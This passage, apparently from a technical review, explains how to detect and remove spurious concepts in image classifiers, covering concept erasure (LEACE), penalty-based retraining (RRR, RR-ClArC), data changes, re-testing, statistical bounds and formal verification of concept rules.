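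They tested this on a VGG16 trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond pictures and 0.5% of the others, and made a white box much more common in pictures with a timestamp. Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction helped slightly on pictures with timestamps but substantially reduced accuracy on clean ones. Projecting out the adjusted direction worked well on both.

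This is good evidence that adjusting directions can help, but the adjustment can't change how the network stores its concepts. If the spurious concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), replacing its direction with (0, 1) protects the valid concept at (1, 0). But projecting out (0, 1) still leaves (0.6, 0) of the spurious concept, so a band-aid adds 0.6 to the valid reading. The adjustment is a full repair only if the spurious concept's true direction was already (0, 1).

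When the overlap is real, the tester can measure the spurious concept along one direction and subtract it along another. The filter (0, 1.25) gives 1 for the spurious concept, (0.6, 0.8), and 0 for the valid one, (1, 0). Multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by the filter's output and subtracting the result reduces the spurious concept to (0, 0) and leaves the valid one unchanged.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, change the network's activations. They train a transformation that separates the unwanted concept from the information the task needs, then apply an existing erasure method. Across their datasets and methods, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 percentage points, while about the same amount of the unwanted concept remained readable. The original network stays fixed, but the transformation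 needs training, which makes this repair more complicated than changing a direction.

### Linear erasure

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) calculates the filter and the pattern directly from the data. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived it in *LEACE* as the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that hides a concept from every linear classifier. For a yes-or-no concept, the method has three steps.

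1. Compute the average activation vector **μ**, the covariance matrix **Σ** of the activations, and the covariance **p** between the activations and the concept label. The vector **p** points along the pattern.
2. Compute the filter **f** = **Σ**⁻¹**p** / (**p**·**Σ**⁻¹**p**), which is scaled so that **f**·**p** = 1.
3. Replace each activation vector **a** with **a** − [**f**·(**a** − **μ**)]**p**.

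In the earlier example, the two neurons have activations (*c* + *d*, *d*), where *c* is the concept and *d* is brightness. LEACE replaces *c* with its average and leaves the brightness in both neurons, whereas plain projection does not. The two methods give the same result when the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this for edits that steer a model away from a concept.

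After the edit, inputs with and without the concept have the same average activation vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex measure of error, if and only if these two averages are equal. Under such a measure, a linear classifier would do at least as well if every input were replaced by its group's average. Since the averages are equal, it would then make the same guess for every input.

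Older linear methods often remove more than necessary. INLP repeatedly trains classifiers and projects out their weights. In the brightness example, projecting out (1, −1) leaves *c*/2 + *d* in both neurons, so half the concept remains, and another projection can remove it only by deleting the brightness too. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the concept readable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

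They also erased parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores correlations between activations. Erasing the same number of random dimensions left the error at 0.69. The gap between the two methods suggests that much of the older method's effect came from removing information unrelated to parts of speech.

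### How an erased concept survives

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose a neuron's output *a* is +1 for blue band-aids, −1 for beige ones and 0 for no band-aid, and the two colours are equally common. The average is 0 with or without a band-aid, so LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer can compute ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(−*a*), which is 1 for every band-aid and 0 otherwise, making the concept linearly readable again without retraining. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that, in an image model, a reader that used squares and products of activations could still recover the concept after projection or LEACE.

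Nonlinear erasure is harder to guarantee. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the concept became steadily harder to recover as the researchers kept fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure risks losing other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a theoretical guarantee, but its method requires training an encoder and decoder.

Belrose and colleagues erase a concept throughout a network by working from the first layer to the last. They fit LEACE at one layer, apply it, and use the edited activations to fit it at the next. Fitting LEACE at every layer of the original network could fail because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

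Further training can also undo an edit. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict professions. This reduced the average gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that any fine-tuning after P-ClArC update only the layers after the projection, because updating earlier layers may move the concept to a new direction.

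The guarantee also applies only to the fitting dataset as a whole, not to new data or to each class separately. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chest X-rays in which 88% of patients with a chest tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Classifiers are known to use the tube, which is a treatment, as a shortcut for the diagnosis.

A perfect score that ignores tubes would be 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. It would average 0.88 for patients with tubes and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces every linear score to have the same average in both groups. If the score still separates the diagnoses by 1 within each group, it must be 0.77 lower for patients with tubes than for patients without tubes who have the same diagnosis. The gap between a collapsed lung with a tube and a healthy lung without one shrinks from 1 to 0.23. A tube now lowers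 the score for a collapsed lung, and it can still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When the concept and the diagnosis are associated, any edit that hides the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis also destroys the linear signal for the diagnosis. Their variant, TC-LEACE, hides the concept only within each diagnosis. It needs labels for both during fitting, but afterwards applies the same edit to every picture. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the performance lost with LEACE. Hiding the concept only within each diagnosis is usually the better goal for repair, since a classifier that does not rely on tubes should still give higher average scores to patients who have them.

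### What to record before editing

Some of the evidence needed to judge an edit is easy to lose once the network has changed. Before editing, the tester should save a copy of the original network and record:

- which outputs the edit should change, which it should leave alone, and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable;
- the layer, the direction, the clean average and the examples used to fit them, along with a separate set of pictures kept for testing;
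- accuracy on clean and biased test sets, broken down by class and by whether the concept is present, since an overall average can hide damage to a small group;
- how much the output changes when the concept is added to an input;
- how well each valid concept can be read, and how much its direction overlaps with the one to be removed;
- the detector's false alarms and misses, if the edit is reactive;
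- the effect of removing random directions of the same number, as a baseline for the disturbance that any edit causes.

The tester can also use the overlaps to predict how much the edit will weaken valid directions. If a valid direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the spurious one, plain projection should reduce its reading by 36%. A much larger drop would suggest that the edit has removed something the tester hadn't measured.

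## Correcting concepts by retraining, and how repairs compare

Editing the activations leaves the later layers unchanged, so they can use only the information that remains. Retraining changes the weights, so the network can learn to use other information. A tester can steer retraining by changing the data, penalising reliance on marked parts of the image, or penalising sensitivity to a concept direction.

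### Changing the training data

The most obvious change is to remove the pictures that contain the spurious concept. For band-aids in ISIC2019, this does fairly little harm, because the labelled ones all appear in a single class, ordinary moles. Rulers appear in every class, so removing the pictures that contain them loses examples of all the diagnoses. Pahde and colleagues point out that removal can discard useful information and requires the full training set, which someone repairing a published network may not have.

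Relabelling helps when the network learned the wrong concept from wrong labels. The tigers in the ImageNet class "tiger cat", for example, belong in another class. But relabelling can't fix the band-aid problem, because the images of moles next to band-aids are already labelled correctly.

The third option is to add the spurious concept to all classes. In an invented example, a training set has 1,000 melanomas, 200 of them with a black circle, and 4,000 benign lesions without one, so every lesion with a circle is a melanoma. If the tester pastes circles onto 800 of the benign images, only 200 of the 1,000 circled lesions are melanomas. This is the same share as in the whole set, 20%, so the circle by itself no longer helps to predict the diagnosis.

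Pictures with real artefacts would be better than pictures with pasted ones, but they may not exist. When Dreyer and colleagues tested their melanoma classifier in the SemanticLens study, they had no pictures of melanomas with band-aids or red skin. Pasted artefacts should vary and look convincing, because otherwise the network may learn to ignore only the pasted ones.

The tester can add the concept to the activations instead of the pictures. Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC), a companion to the projection method P-ClArC, does this during a short round of further training, called *fine-tuning*. It moves every picture's activations along the concept direction until they reach the average for pictures with the artefact. The tester needs only enough labelled pictures to fit the direction, and the training takes no longer than usual.

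### Penalising reliance on image regions

Ross and colleagues introduced Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) in 2017. It keeps the training data and adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty.

For a picture **x** with pixels *x*ᵢ, the penalty is

Σ [*m*ᵢ × ∂ log *f*(**x**) / ∂*x*ᵢ]²,

where *f*(**x**) is the network's output. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 for pixels that belong to the artefact and 0 elsewhere. If a small change to a timestamp pixel would change the output, the penalty grows, and training adjusts the weights to make the output less sensitive to that pixel. Changes to the lesion cost nothing.

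This requires a mask for every affected picture, and drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work. Pahde and colleagues also tried masks computed from heatmaps of a concept direction. For a VGG16 trained on skin pictures with a planted black circle, accuracy on pictures with the circle was 70–73% with computed masks and 73% with exact ones. For a ResNet50, it was 43–44% and 51%, respectively.

Masks don't help when an artefact affects the whole image. If the whole image has been brightened, the mask covers all of it, and training penalizes the network for using any part of the image. Masks are also a problem when a ruler lies across the lesion, because the masked pixels may also carry valid information.

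### Penalising a concept direction

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety* (2024), moved the penalty from pixels to concepts. Their method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), uses

penalty = [∇*h*(**a**) · **v**]²,

where **v** is the spurious concept's direction and *h*(**a**) is the class score that the later layers compute from the activations **a**. The quantity in brackets is the concept sensitivity from TCAV, so training pushes it towards zero. The tester needs yes-or-no concept labels for enough pictures to fit the direction, but no masks. The layers up to the one containing **v** stay frozen during fine-tuning, so that the direction stays valid.

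In the earlier example of two overlapping concepts, retraining can remove the spurious concept's effect on the class score without weakening the valid one's, which projection can't do. The spurious concept lies along (0.6, 0.8) and the valid one along (1, 0). If the class score is *a*₁, its gradient is (1, 0) and the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Fine-tuning can bring the penalty to zero by changing the score to *a*₁ − 0.75*a*₂. The spurious concept then adds 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0, while the valid one still adds 1, compared with 0.64 after projection.

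Ignoring both concepts would also bring the penalty to zero. The classification loss prevents this only if the valid concept helps predict the labels in the training data.

When a model has several classes, the tester can penalise just one class's sensitivity to a concept. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures of tench, a kind of fish, and made the model unlearn the timestamp for that class only. The model stayed accurate on classes such as "digital clock" and "scoreboard", which legitimately depend on similar features. Accuracy on these classes fell clearly with projection and A-ClArC, which apply to all classes at once.

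Penalising all classes together can miss effects that cancel out. If a timestamp raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2, their sum doesn't change, and a penalty on the sum would be zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each class a random plus or minus sign for every picture. In this example, the penalty is then 0 half the time and 16 the other half, so it averages 8, the sum of the two squared sensitivities.

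The comparison covered three image classifiers and four datasets. Three datasets had planted artefacts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, timestamps in ImageNet pictures, and an almost invisible message in the pixel values of skin pictures. The fourth, CelebA, had no planted artefact, but the classifiers had learned that a collar suggests the hair isn't blond, because the data contained many dark-haired men in suits.

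RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on pictures with the artefact in all 12 combinations, though projection tied with it in one. Its accuracy on clean pictures fell by between 0 and 5.5 percentage points. For VGG16 on the brightened X-rays, RR-ClArC raised accuracy from 49.8% to 77.7%, while RRR left it at 49.8%, as expected for an artefact without a location. RR-ClArC lengthened VGG16's training by about 20%, compared with 73% for RRR, because it traces gradients back only as far as the chosen layer.

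The main difficulty is choosing λ. If it's too small, nothing changes, and if it's too large, the penalty also suppresses valid concepts that overlap with the spurious one. In the medical study by Pahde and colleagues, the values that worked best for RR-ClArC on validation data ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, probably in part because the penalty depends on arbitrary scales. Doubling the length of **v**, for instance, quadruples the penalty. The tester therefore has to search a very wide range of values for each network.

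### Choosing new data from the network's mistakes

All these methods assume that someone has already identified the spurious concept. Some newer pipelines combine finding the spurious concept with changing the data. An early example, Discover and Cure (Wu et al., 2023), uses concepts to identify spurious correlations and then changes the training data to weaken them.

In *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment* (2026), Chai, Qi and colleagues present AACA, a five-step method that starts from individual mistakes and generates pictures of what the network should have used. In one case, a scene classifier labelled an art studio as a museum because it relied on a leather bag and overlooked a camera.

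1. Select some validation pictures and compute a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced each prediction.
2. Ask people to look at each picture and its heatmap, then name the concept that confused the network and a valid concept that it should use. Keep the ten most common concepts of each type for every class.
3. Give an image generator prompts that combine a class with a valid concept, such as a photo of an art studio containing a camera.
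4. Rank the generated pictures, favouring those that the network is unsure about and that look least like the confusing concepts.
5. Add the top pictures to the training data and retrain.

Chai and colleagues tried this on 12 indoor scenes from Places365, a collection of labelled scene photographs, using a large vision transformer. Crowd workers annotated 240 pictures at $1.35 per task. Adding 1,500 generated pictures to a training set of up to 60,000 raised accuracy from 86.75% to 89.92%. Adding 2,000 generated pictures without the ranking step lowered accuracy from 86.75% to 85.25%.

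This shows that the new data improved the classifier, but not that the classifier stopped relying on leather bags. The accuracy figures come from ordinary validation pictures, not from pictures with a confusing concept inserted into every class. The example pictures also came from the validation set, and the additions brought the mix of objects in the training data closer to the mix in that set, which may explain some of the gain. Adding randomly selected pictures gave accuracy between 84.4% and 86.9%, with no clear trend as the number of pictures grew, so a one-point difference between methods means little.

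AACA generates and selects pictures automatically but still needs people to name the concepts. Chai and colleagues also had GPT-4 list ten concepts for each scene, which raised accuracy to only 87.42%. They conclude that people remain crucial, partly because GPT-4 suggested coarse concepts such as "computer" where people wrote "laptop". But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw the network's mistakes and heatmaps, while GPT-4 was asked only what distinguishes each scene. A current model that saw the same evidence might do much better.

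*LVLM Aided Alignment of Task Specific Vision Models* (Koebler, 2026) uses a large vision-language model to help bring a small classifier into line with human specifications, without detailed human feedback. On synthetic and real data, this reduced the classifier's dependence on spurious features and group-specific biases.

### Pruning and retraining a melanoma classifier

Dreyer and colleagues compared two repairs of the VGG-16 melanoma classifier they had audited with SemanticLens. In the first, they pruned the 40 neurons they had labelled as artefact detectors, out of 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they used the pictures that most strongly activated those neurons to find and remove training pictures with artefacts, pasted hand-made artefacts onto random training pictures, and retrained the classifier.

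Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test pictures, and for melanoma it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Dreyer and colleagues then added artefacts to these pictures. They pasted in rulers and band-aids cut from real photographs, and imitated red skin by blending every pixel with 30% of a uniform pink. The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to these changes than the original. With the red tint, it still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on non-melanoma pictures. Only retraining greatly reduced the sensitivity to all three artefacts.

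The tint result is odd, though, because the audit had found that the red-skin neurons supported the non-melanoma answer. If the tint worked mainly through them, the network should have called more pictures non-melanoma, and its accuracy on non-melanoma pictures should have risen. The tint also recolours the lesion, and colour is a legitimate sign of melanoma, so much of the damage may have come through neurons that nobody had reason to prune. The experiment is good evidence that pruning the named neurons doesn't make a network robust to redness, but weaker evidence that pruning failed to remove the red-skin concept.

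The retrained network also had an advantage because it was trained on pasted artefacts and tested on artificially added ones. Dreyer and colleagues removed pictures and pasted in artefacts at the same time, so the result can't show which change produced it.

### Four repairs on medical images

In a broader comparison, Pahde and colleagues applied RRR, RR-ClArC, plain projection (P-ClArC) and reactive projection to classifiers with planted artefacts: the black circle in skin pictures, the timestamp in endoscopy pictures and the extra brightness in chest X-rays. They left out RRR for the X-rays because brightness has no location to mask. The table gives ResNet50's accuracy on clean test pictures, then its accuracy when every test picture has the artefact.

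| Repair | Skin: clean / biased | Endoscopy: clean / biased | X-ray: clean / biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 28% | 97% / 62% | 81% / 44% |
| RRR | 84% / 51% | 97% / 82% | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86% / 76% | 97% / 96% | 82% / 79% |
| Plain projection | 82% / 59% | 83% / 92% | 72% / 76% |
| Reactive projection | 87% / 60% | 97% / 92% | 81% / 76% |

RR-ClArC nearly closed the gap on the endoscopy pictures and X-rays, and came closest on the skin pictures. Plain projection lowered the endoscopy classifier's accuracy on clean pictures to 83%, compared with 97% for the reactive version, and the two did equally well on biased pictures. For VGG16 on skin pictures, plain projection cut clean accuracy from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%.

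Pahde and colleagues also measured the share of relevance that fell on the artefact's pixels and how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Lower is better for both, and the second measure can be at most 0.5.

| Repair | Relevance: skin | Relevance: endoscopy | TCAV: skin | TCAV: endoscopy | TCAV: X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| RRR | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.30 | – |
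| RR-ClArC | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Plain projection | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Reactive projection | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

These measures don't always agree with accuracy. On the X-rays, projection raised biased accuracy from 44% to 76% but barely changed the TCAV score. On the endoscopy pictures, projection removed the most relevance from the timestamp, but RR-ClArC was more accurate. RR-ClArC's TCAV scores are also less impressive than they look, because the method trains the network to reduce the sensitivity that TCAV measures.

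The ranking depends heavily on the network. The next table gives accuracy on biased pictures for two other architectures.

| Network and data | No repair | RRR | RR-ClArC | Reactive projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin | 25% | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| VGG16, endoscopy | 67% | 96% | 95% | 89% |
| VGG16, X-ray | 53% | – | 82% | 78% |
| Vision Transformer, skin | 27% | 59% | 31% | 30% |
| Vision Transformer, endoscopy | 42% | 54% | 42% | 42% |
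| Vision Transformer, X-ray | 25% | – | 31% | 32% |

RR-ClArC barely helped the Vision Transformer, although it reduced the measured concept sensitivity to 0.00 on all three datasets. The artefacts were easy to detect in this network, since directions in its last layer separated pictures containing them from those without at an AUC of at least 0.97. Projection also failed, while RRR, which works on pixels and uses no concept direction, helped on both datasets where it could be applied. The most likely explanation is that a single direction captured only part of what each artefact changed in the activations.

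Projection was the best repair for the electrocardiograms. Static in one channel made the network misclassify 43% of the patients without a thickened heart muscle as having one. RRR reduced this to 32%, RR-ClArC to 9% and both versions of projection to 2%, with no loss of clean accuracy. The problem would have been hard to see from overall accuracy, which was 94% with the static and 96% without.

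### Why removing a shortcut isn't enough

On the skin pictures, RR-ClArC and reactive projection left ResNet50 with the same share of relevance on the black circle, 0.42. But accuracy on biased pictures was 76% with RR-ClArC and only 60% with projection. Pahde and colleagues explain a similar gap for VGG16 by noting that editing, unlike fine-tuning, does not let the network learn an alternative.

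But a penalty specifies only what the network shouldn't use. If every husky in the training data wears a harness, a network penalised for using snow may switch to harnesses. Dreyer and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2023), who found that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others. To teach the right strategy, the training data must include pictures that the network can't classify any other way, such as huskies without harnesses and wolves in snow.

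Because RR-ClArC freezes the earlier layers, it can change how the later layers combine existing concepts but can't add a concept that the frozen layers don't compute. In the ResNet that Dreyer and colleagues audited for "ox", no neuron matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford, and they suggest adding training data. Similarly, broadening a "dog" unit that fires only on heads seen from the front requires pictures of dogs from other angles, and the layers that build the unit have to be free to change.

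### When each repair is worth its cost

Reactive projection is worth trying first if the tester has a good concept direction, because it needs no training and is easy to undo. Its result also helps show whether retraining is worthwhile. On the endoscopy pictures, it brought ResNet50 to 92% on biased pictures, against 97% on clean ones, so retraining could add at most about five points. On the skin pictures the gap was 27 points, and retraining with RR-ClArC recovered 16 of them.

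RR-ClArC is usually the next step for a convolutional network, especially if the artefact has no clear location or is valid for some classes. It needs training data and a search for λ, but only a short fine-tuning run. RRR is worth the extra time and masks when the artefact has a clear location and direction-based repairs don't work, as with the Vision Transformer.

Changing the data and retraining more of the network takes the most resources. It's justified when a valid concept is missing or too narrow, when the network can rely on any of several shortcuts, or when less intensive repairs leave a large gap. It can also be the simplest choice for a small network if the tester can insert the artefact convincingly. For example, pasting rulers onto pictures of every class doesn't require a concept direction or a mask for each picture.

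## Checking the repair and proving properties

A repair can work on the pictures that exposed the flaw and fail on others. It can also damage concepts the network already represented correctly, or push the network towards a different shortcut. The tester therefore has to retest the network after every repair and compare it with the saved copy of the original.

### The order of the re-test

It makes sense to start with the tests that are cheapest and most likely to rule out a repair.

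1. Repeat the original failure. If a band-aid changed the melanoma classifier's answer on certain pictures, run those pictures again. Passing is weak evidence, because the repair may have used them.
2. Try new examples of the failure, with band-aids of other colours and shapes on lesions of every class.
3. Measure performance on clean pictures, class by class.
4. Check neighbouring concepts, especially those whose directions overlap with the repaired one.
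5. Search the whole network again for shortcuts that may have replaced the old one.

The new examples should cover every class because a concept direction may work for only one class. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), an early version of the paper on the projection method P-ClArC, describes how researchers added a colour to handwritten digits of all classes. In this test, accuracy after projection varied widely, possibly because they had fitted each direction to a single class.

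The new examples should also pair the shortcut with a class other than the one it suggests. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), the unrepaired network was more accurate on pictures with the spurious feature than on clean ones, because the feature indicated the correct class. Ordinary fine-tuning widened this gap. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, uses inputs that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. It compares how often the classifier predicts the suggested label with and without the cue. For an example with images, suppose a classifier predicts melanoma for 30 of 200 pictures of benign lesions with a ruler, but for only 12 of 200 without one (invented figures). A difference this large would be very unlikely if rulers had no effect.

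The original network needs the same test, because a repair can't help much if the network barely used the shortcut. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares repairs on test sets that reverse the training correlation. On altered handwritten digits, the repairs gave no substantial benefit unless more than 85% of the training pictures with the shortcut belonged to the associated class. At 95%, most repairs raised the AUC by about 5 to 10 points.

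Small losses on clean pictures are easy to miss. The hand X-ray test set in the RR-ClArC study by Dreyer and colleagues had about 1,260 pictures, so each accuracy figure had a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A tester can detect smaller changes by comparing the original and repaired networks picture by picture. If the repair breaks 25 correct answers and fixes 12 wrong ones, accuracy falls by about one point, but the difference of 13 answers is about twice what chance would typically produce.

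To find neighbouring concepts, Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to every ImageNet test picture and selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most, including "digital clock". They then compared the change in accuracy on these classes with the change on all classes. In ResNet-18, projection unexpectedly improved accuracy on the selected classes. An unexpected gain like this can also be a side effect, because projection gives every picture the same value along the timestamp direction and so adds some of that direction to pictures that had less.

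Neurons that have become much more relevant since the repair are a good place to start the final search, which shouldn't stop at the first substitute. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that a group of failures may come from one shortcut, several, or a lack of useful evidence in the pictures.

### Measuring something the repair didn't optimise

RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along a concept direction **v**, so near-zero sensitivity along **v** shows only that the penalty worked. The network may still use the concept.

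Suppose the concept really lies along **p**, both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is *s*. If the gradient **g** is at right angles to **v**, the remaining sensitivity to the concept, **g**·**p**, can still be as large as

‖**g**‖ √(1 − *s*²).

This is 44% of the gradient's length for *s* = 0.9 and 80% for *s* = 0.6. In VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues measured average similarities above 0.9 for patterns and below 0.6 for directions from classifiers and other regressions. So even a good direction can leave a substantial effect unmeasured.

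Their results for a ResNet-18 that associated timestamps with the fish class "tench" show how much the choice of measure matters. The first column gives the average size of the sensitivity as a share of its original value.

| Repair | Sensitivity along the direction | Relevance on the timestamp | Accuracy with a timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.4% | 52.9% |
| RRR | 48% | 7.1% | 59.1% |
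| Projection | 44% | 13.5% | 61.7% |
| A-ClArC | 20% | 11.3% | 63.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 12% | 10.1% | 64.0% |

RR-ClArC and RRR each did best on the measure closest to their own penalty. RRR, which penalises the use of timestamp pixels, reduced relevance on those pixels the most but recovered the least accuracy. RR-ClArC had a more extreme result on the Vision Transformer in the previous section, where it reduced measured sensitivity to zero but barely improved the model's answers.

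TCAV scores can also mislead because they don't measure the size of the sensitivity. In a VGG-16 that classified hair colour, A-ClArC moved the score for collars from 0.37 to 0.44, closer to the neutral value of 0.5, but the average size of the sensitivity rose slightly.

Fitting a direction to new examples gives better evidence, especially in a layer that the repair changed. RR-ClArC freezes the layers up to the one containing **v**, so refitting there on the same pictures would give **v** again. A probe in those layers will detect band-aids as well as it did before, even if the repair worked. Changing the input and observing the network's answer gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a direction. The changes should differ from those used in the repair. If the repair retrained the network with pasted band-aids, the test should use photographs of real ones.

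### How much passing a test proves

Suppose the tester adds band-aids to 300 pictures and the repaired classifier's answer never changes. If the classifier's true failure rate is *p* and the pictures are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

With zero failures in *n* samples, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pictures with no failures. A single failure among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. A failure here means a changed answer, not a wrong one, since a classifier with 87% accuracy would get about 39 of the 300 pictures wrong even without band-aids.

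The bound depends on three conditions that are easy to break.

- The samples must be independent. If the 300 pictures come from 30 patients, and each patient's pictures all pass or fail together, there are really only 30 samples and the bound is about 10%.
- The tester must not have used the pictures to choose the repair. If 20 repairs each have a failure rate of 1% and the tester tries each on a separate set of 300 pictures, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes without a failure.
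- The pictures must come from the population of interest. A test with pasted band-aids gives a bound for pasted band-aids.

Even a good sample can miss rare failures. If one band-aid in 200 is transparent, and transparent band-aids always change the answer, a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none. This is consistent with the bound, since the overall failure rate is only 0.5%, but a low overall rate doesn't protect patients with transparent band-aids.

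### Proving a rule for a whole set of inputs

Formal verification can cover every input in a set, including inputs nobody has tried. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verification query as a network, an input property and an output property. A solver decides whether any input that satisfies the input property produces an output that satisfies the output property. If the output property describes a violation and no such input exists, the solver has proved that the violation cannot occur for any input in that set.

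A concept is represented here as a *half-space*, the region on one side of a linear classifier's boundary, where **h**·**a** exceeds a cut-off. The small example below applies the rule "octagonal implies stop sign" to all pictures that differ only slightly from one photograph.

1. Bound the activations. Suppose neuron 1 computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂), where pixel *x*₁ can range from 0.45 to 0.55 and *x*₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. Its lowest possible output is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and its highest is 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. Suppose a similar calculation gives 0.2 to 0.5 for neuron 2.
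2. Keep only the part of this region where the concept is present. Here, the concept classifier detects "octagonal" when *a*₁ + *a*₂ ≥ 1.
3. Find the worst case. Suppose the network answers "stop sign" when *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ > 1.1. In the octagonal part, *a*₁ + 2*a*₂ = (*a*₁ + *a*₂) + *a*₂ ≥ 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the rule holds for every picture in the set.

Without the second step, the worst case would be 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and the proof would fail. The point (0.6, 0.2) doesn't break the rule, because the concept classifier doesn't label it octagonal.

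A failed proof doesn't mean the rule is false, because the bounds may include combinations of neuron outputs that no picture produces. For example, if *x* ranges from 0 to 1 and two neurons output *x* and 1 − *x*, their sum is always 1, but bounding each neuron separately allows any sum from 0 to 2. Solvers therefore often split the input set and try to prove the rule for each part. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) speeds this up by using the unsafe outputs to narrow down which inputs could cause them.

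The tester can also use a proof to check a repair. Suppose the last layer is linear, and the correct class scores at least 0.2 higher than every other class throughout the set. If adding one unit of the band-aid pattern reduces each of these margins by at most 0.05, adding less than four units can't change the answer.

### Stating rules with a vision-language model

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024), Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues tried to prove such rules for a ResNet18. Their rules compare the strength of two concepts, for example "if the network predicts a truck, wheels must be stronger than ears".

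They got the concept directions from CLIP by averaging its vectors for several captions about each concept. They also fitted a linear map from the ResNet's activations **a** to CLIP's space, **Ma** + **d**. A concept's strength is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and its direction **q**. If each **q** has length 1, wheels are stronger than ears when

(**Ma** + **d**) · (**q**(wheels) − **q**(ears)) > 0.

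This is a half-space, and the ResNet's last layer is also linear, so a standard solver could check each rule within seconds.

The difficulty was deciding which inputs to cover. Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, which has 26,000 photographs in ten classes. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 activations across pictures that the network assigned to that class, rather than calculating bounds from the pixels. They then allowed every combination within those ranges. The solver found violations, many of which the researchers attribute to unrealistic combinations. Using only correctly classified pictures made the violations smaller, and so did dividing the trucks into 11 groups. Two of these groups satisfied every rule, but each contained only one valid input, so each proof covered no more than testing that input would.

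Mangal and colleagues showed that a solver can handle a large network's last layer, but they proved rules only for small regions. A new photograph of a truck may fall outside the recorded ranges, where the proof doesn't apply.

Some of the same researchers later used the map for statistical checks. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) took pictures that CLIP classified correctly and the ResNet didn't. They mapped the ResNet's activations into CLIP's space and had CLIP classify them. If CLIP's answer changed, they attributed the error to the earlier layers, which produce the activations. Otherwise, they attributed it to the last layer. They attributed about 40% of ordinary errors and 90% of errors from adversarial attacks to the earlier layers. This helps in choosing a repair, since retraining only the last layer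 is unlikely to help if the activations are wrong. But a poor map can also change CLIP's answer, so some errors may be attributed to the wrong layers.

Hu and colleagues also checked new pictures as they arrived by comparing the rules each one satisfied with the rules typical of correct and incorrect answers. This identified errors with about 80% accuracy.

### Using rules as alarms and for retraining

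Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, used fuzzy logic to monitor whether two object detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, followed the rule that body parts belong to a person. They attached linear classifiers for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles to hidden layers and compared their outputs with the detector's own at every position in the image. If *b* is the body-part output and *q* the person output, one version of the alarm is *b*(1 − *q*), which is 1 minus the rule's truth value. An arm output of 0.9 where the person output is 0.1 gives an alarm of 0.81, so the detector has probably missed a person whose arm its hidden layers encode.

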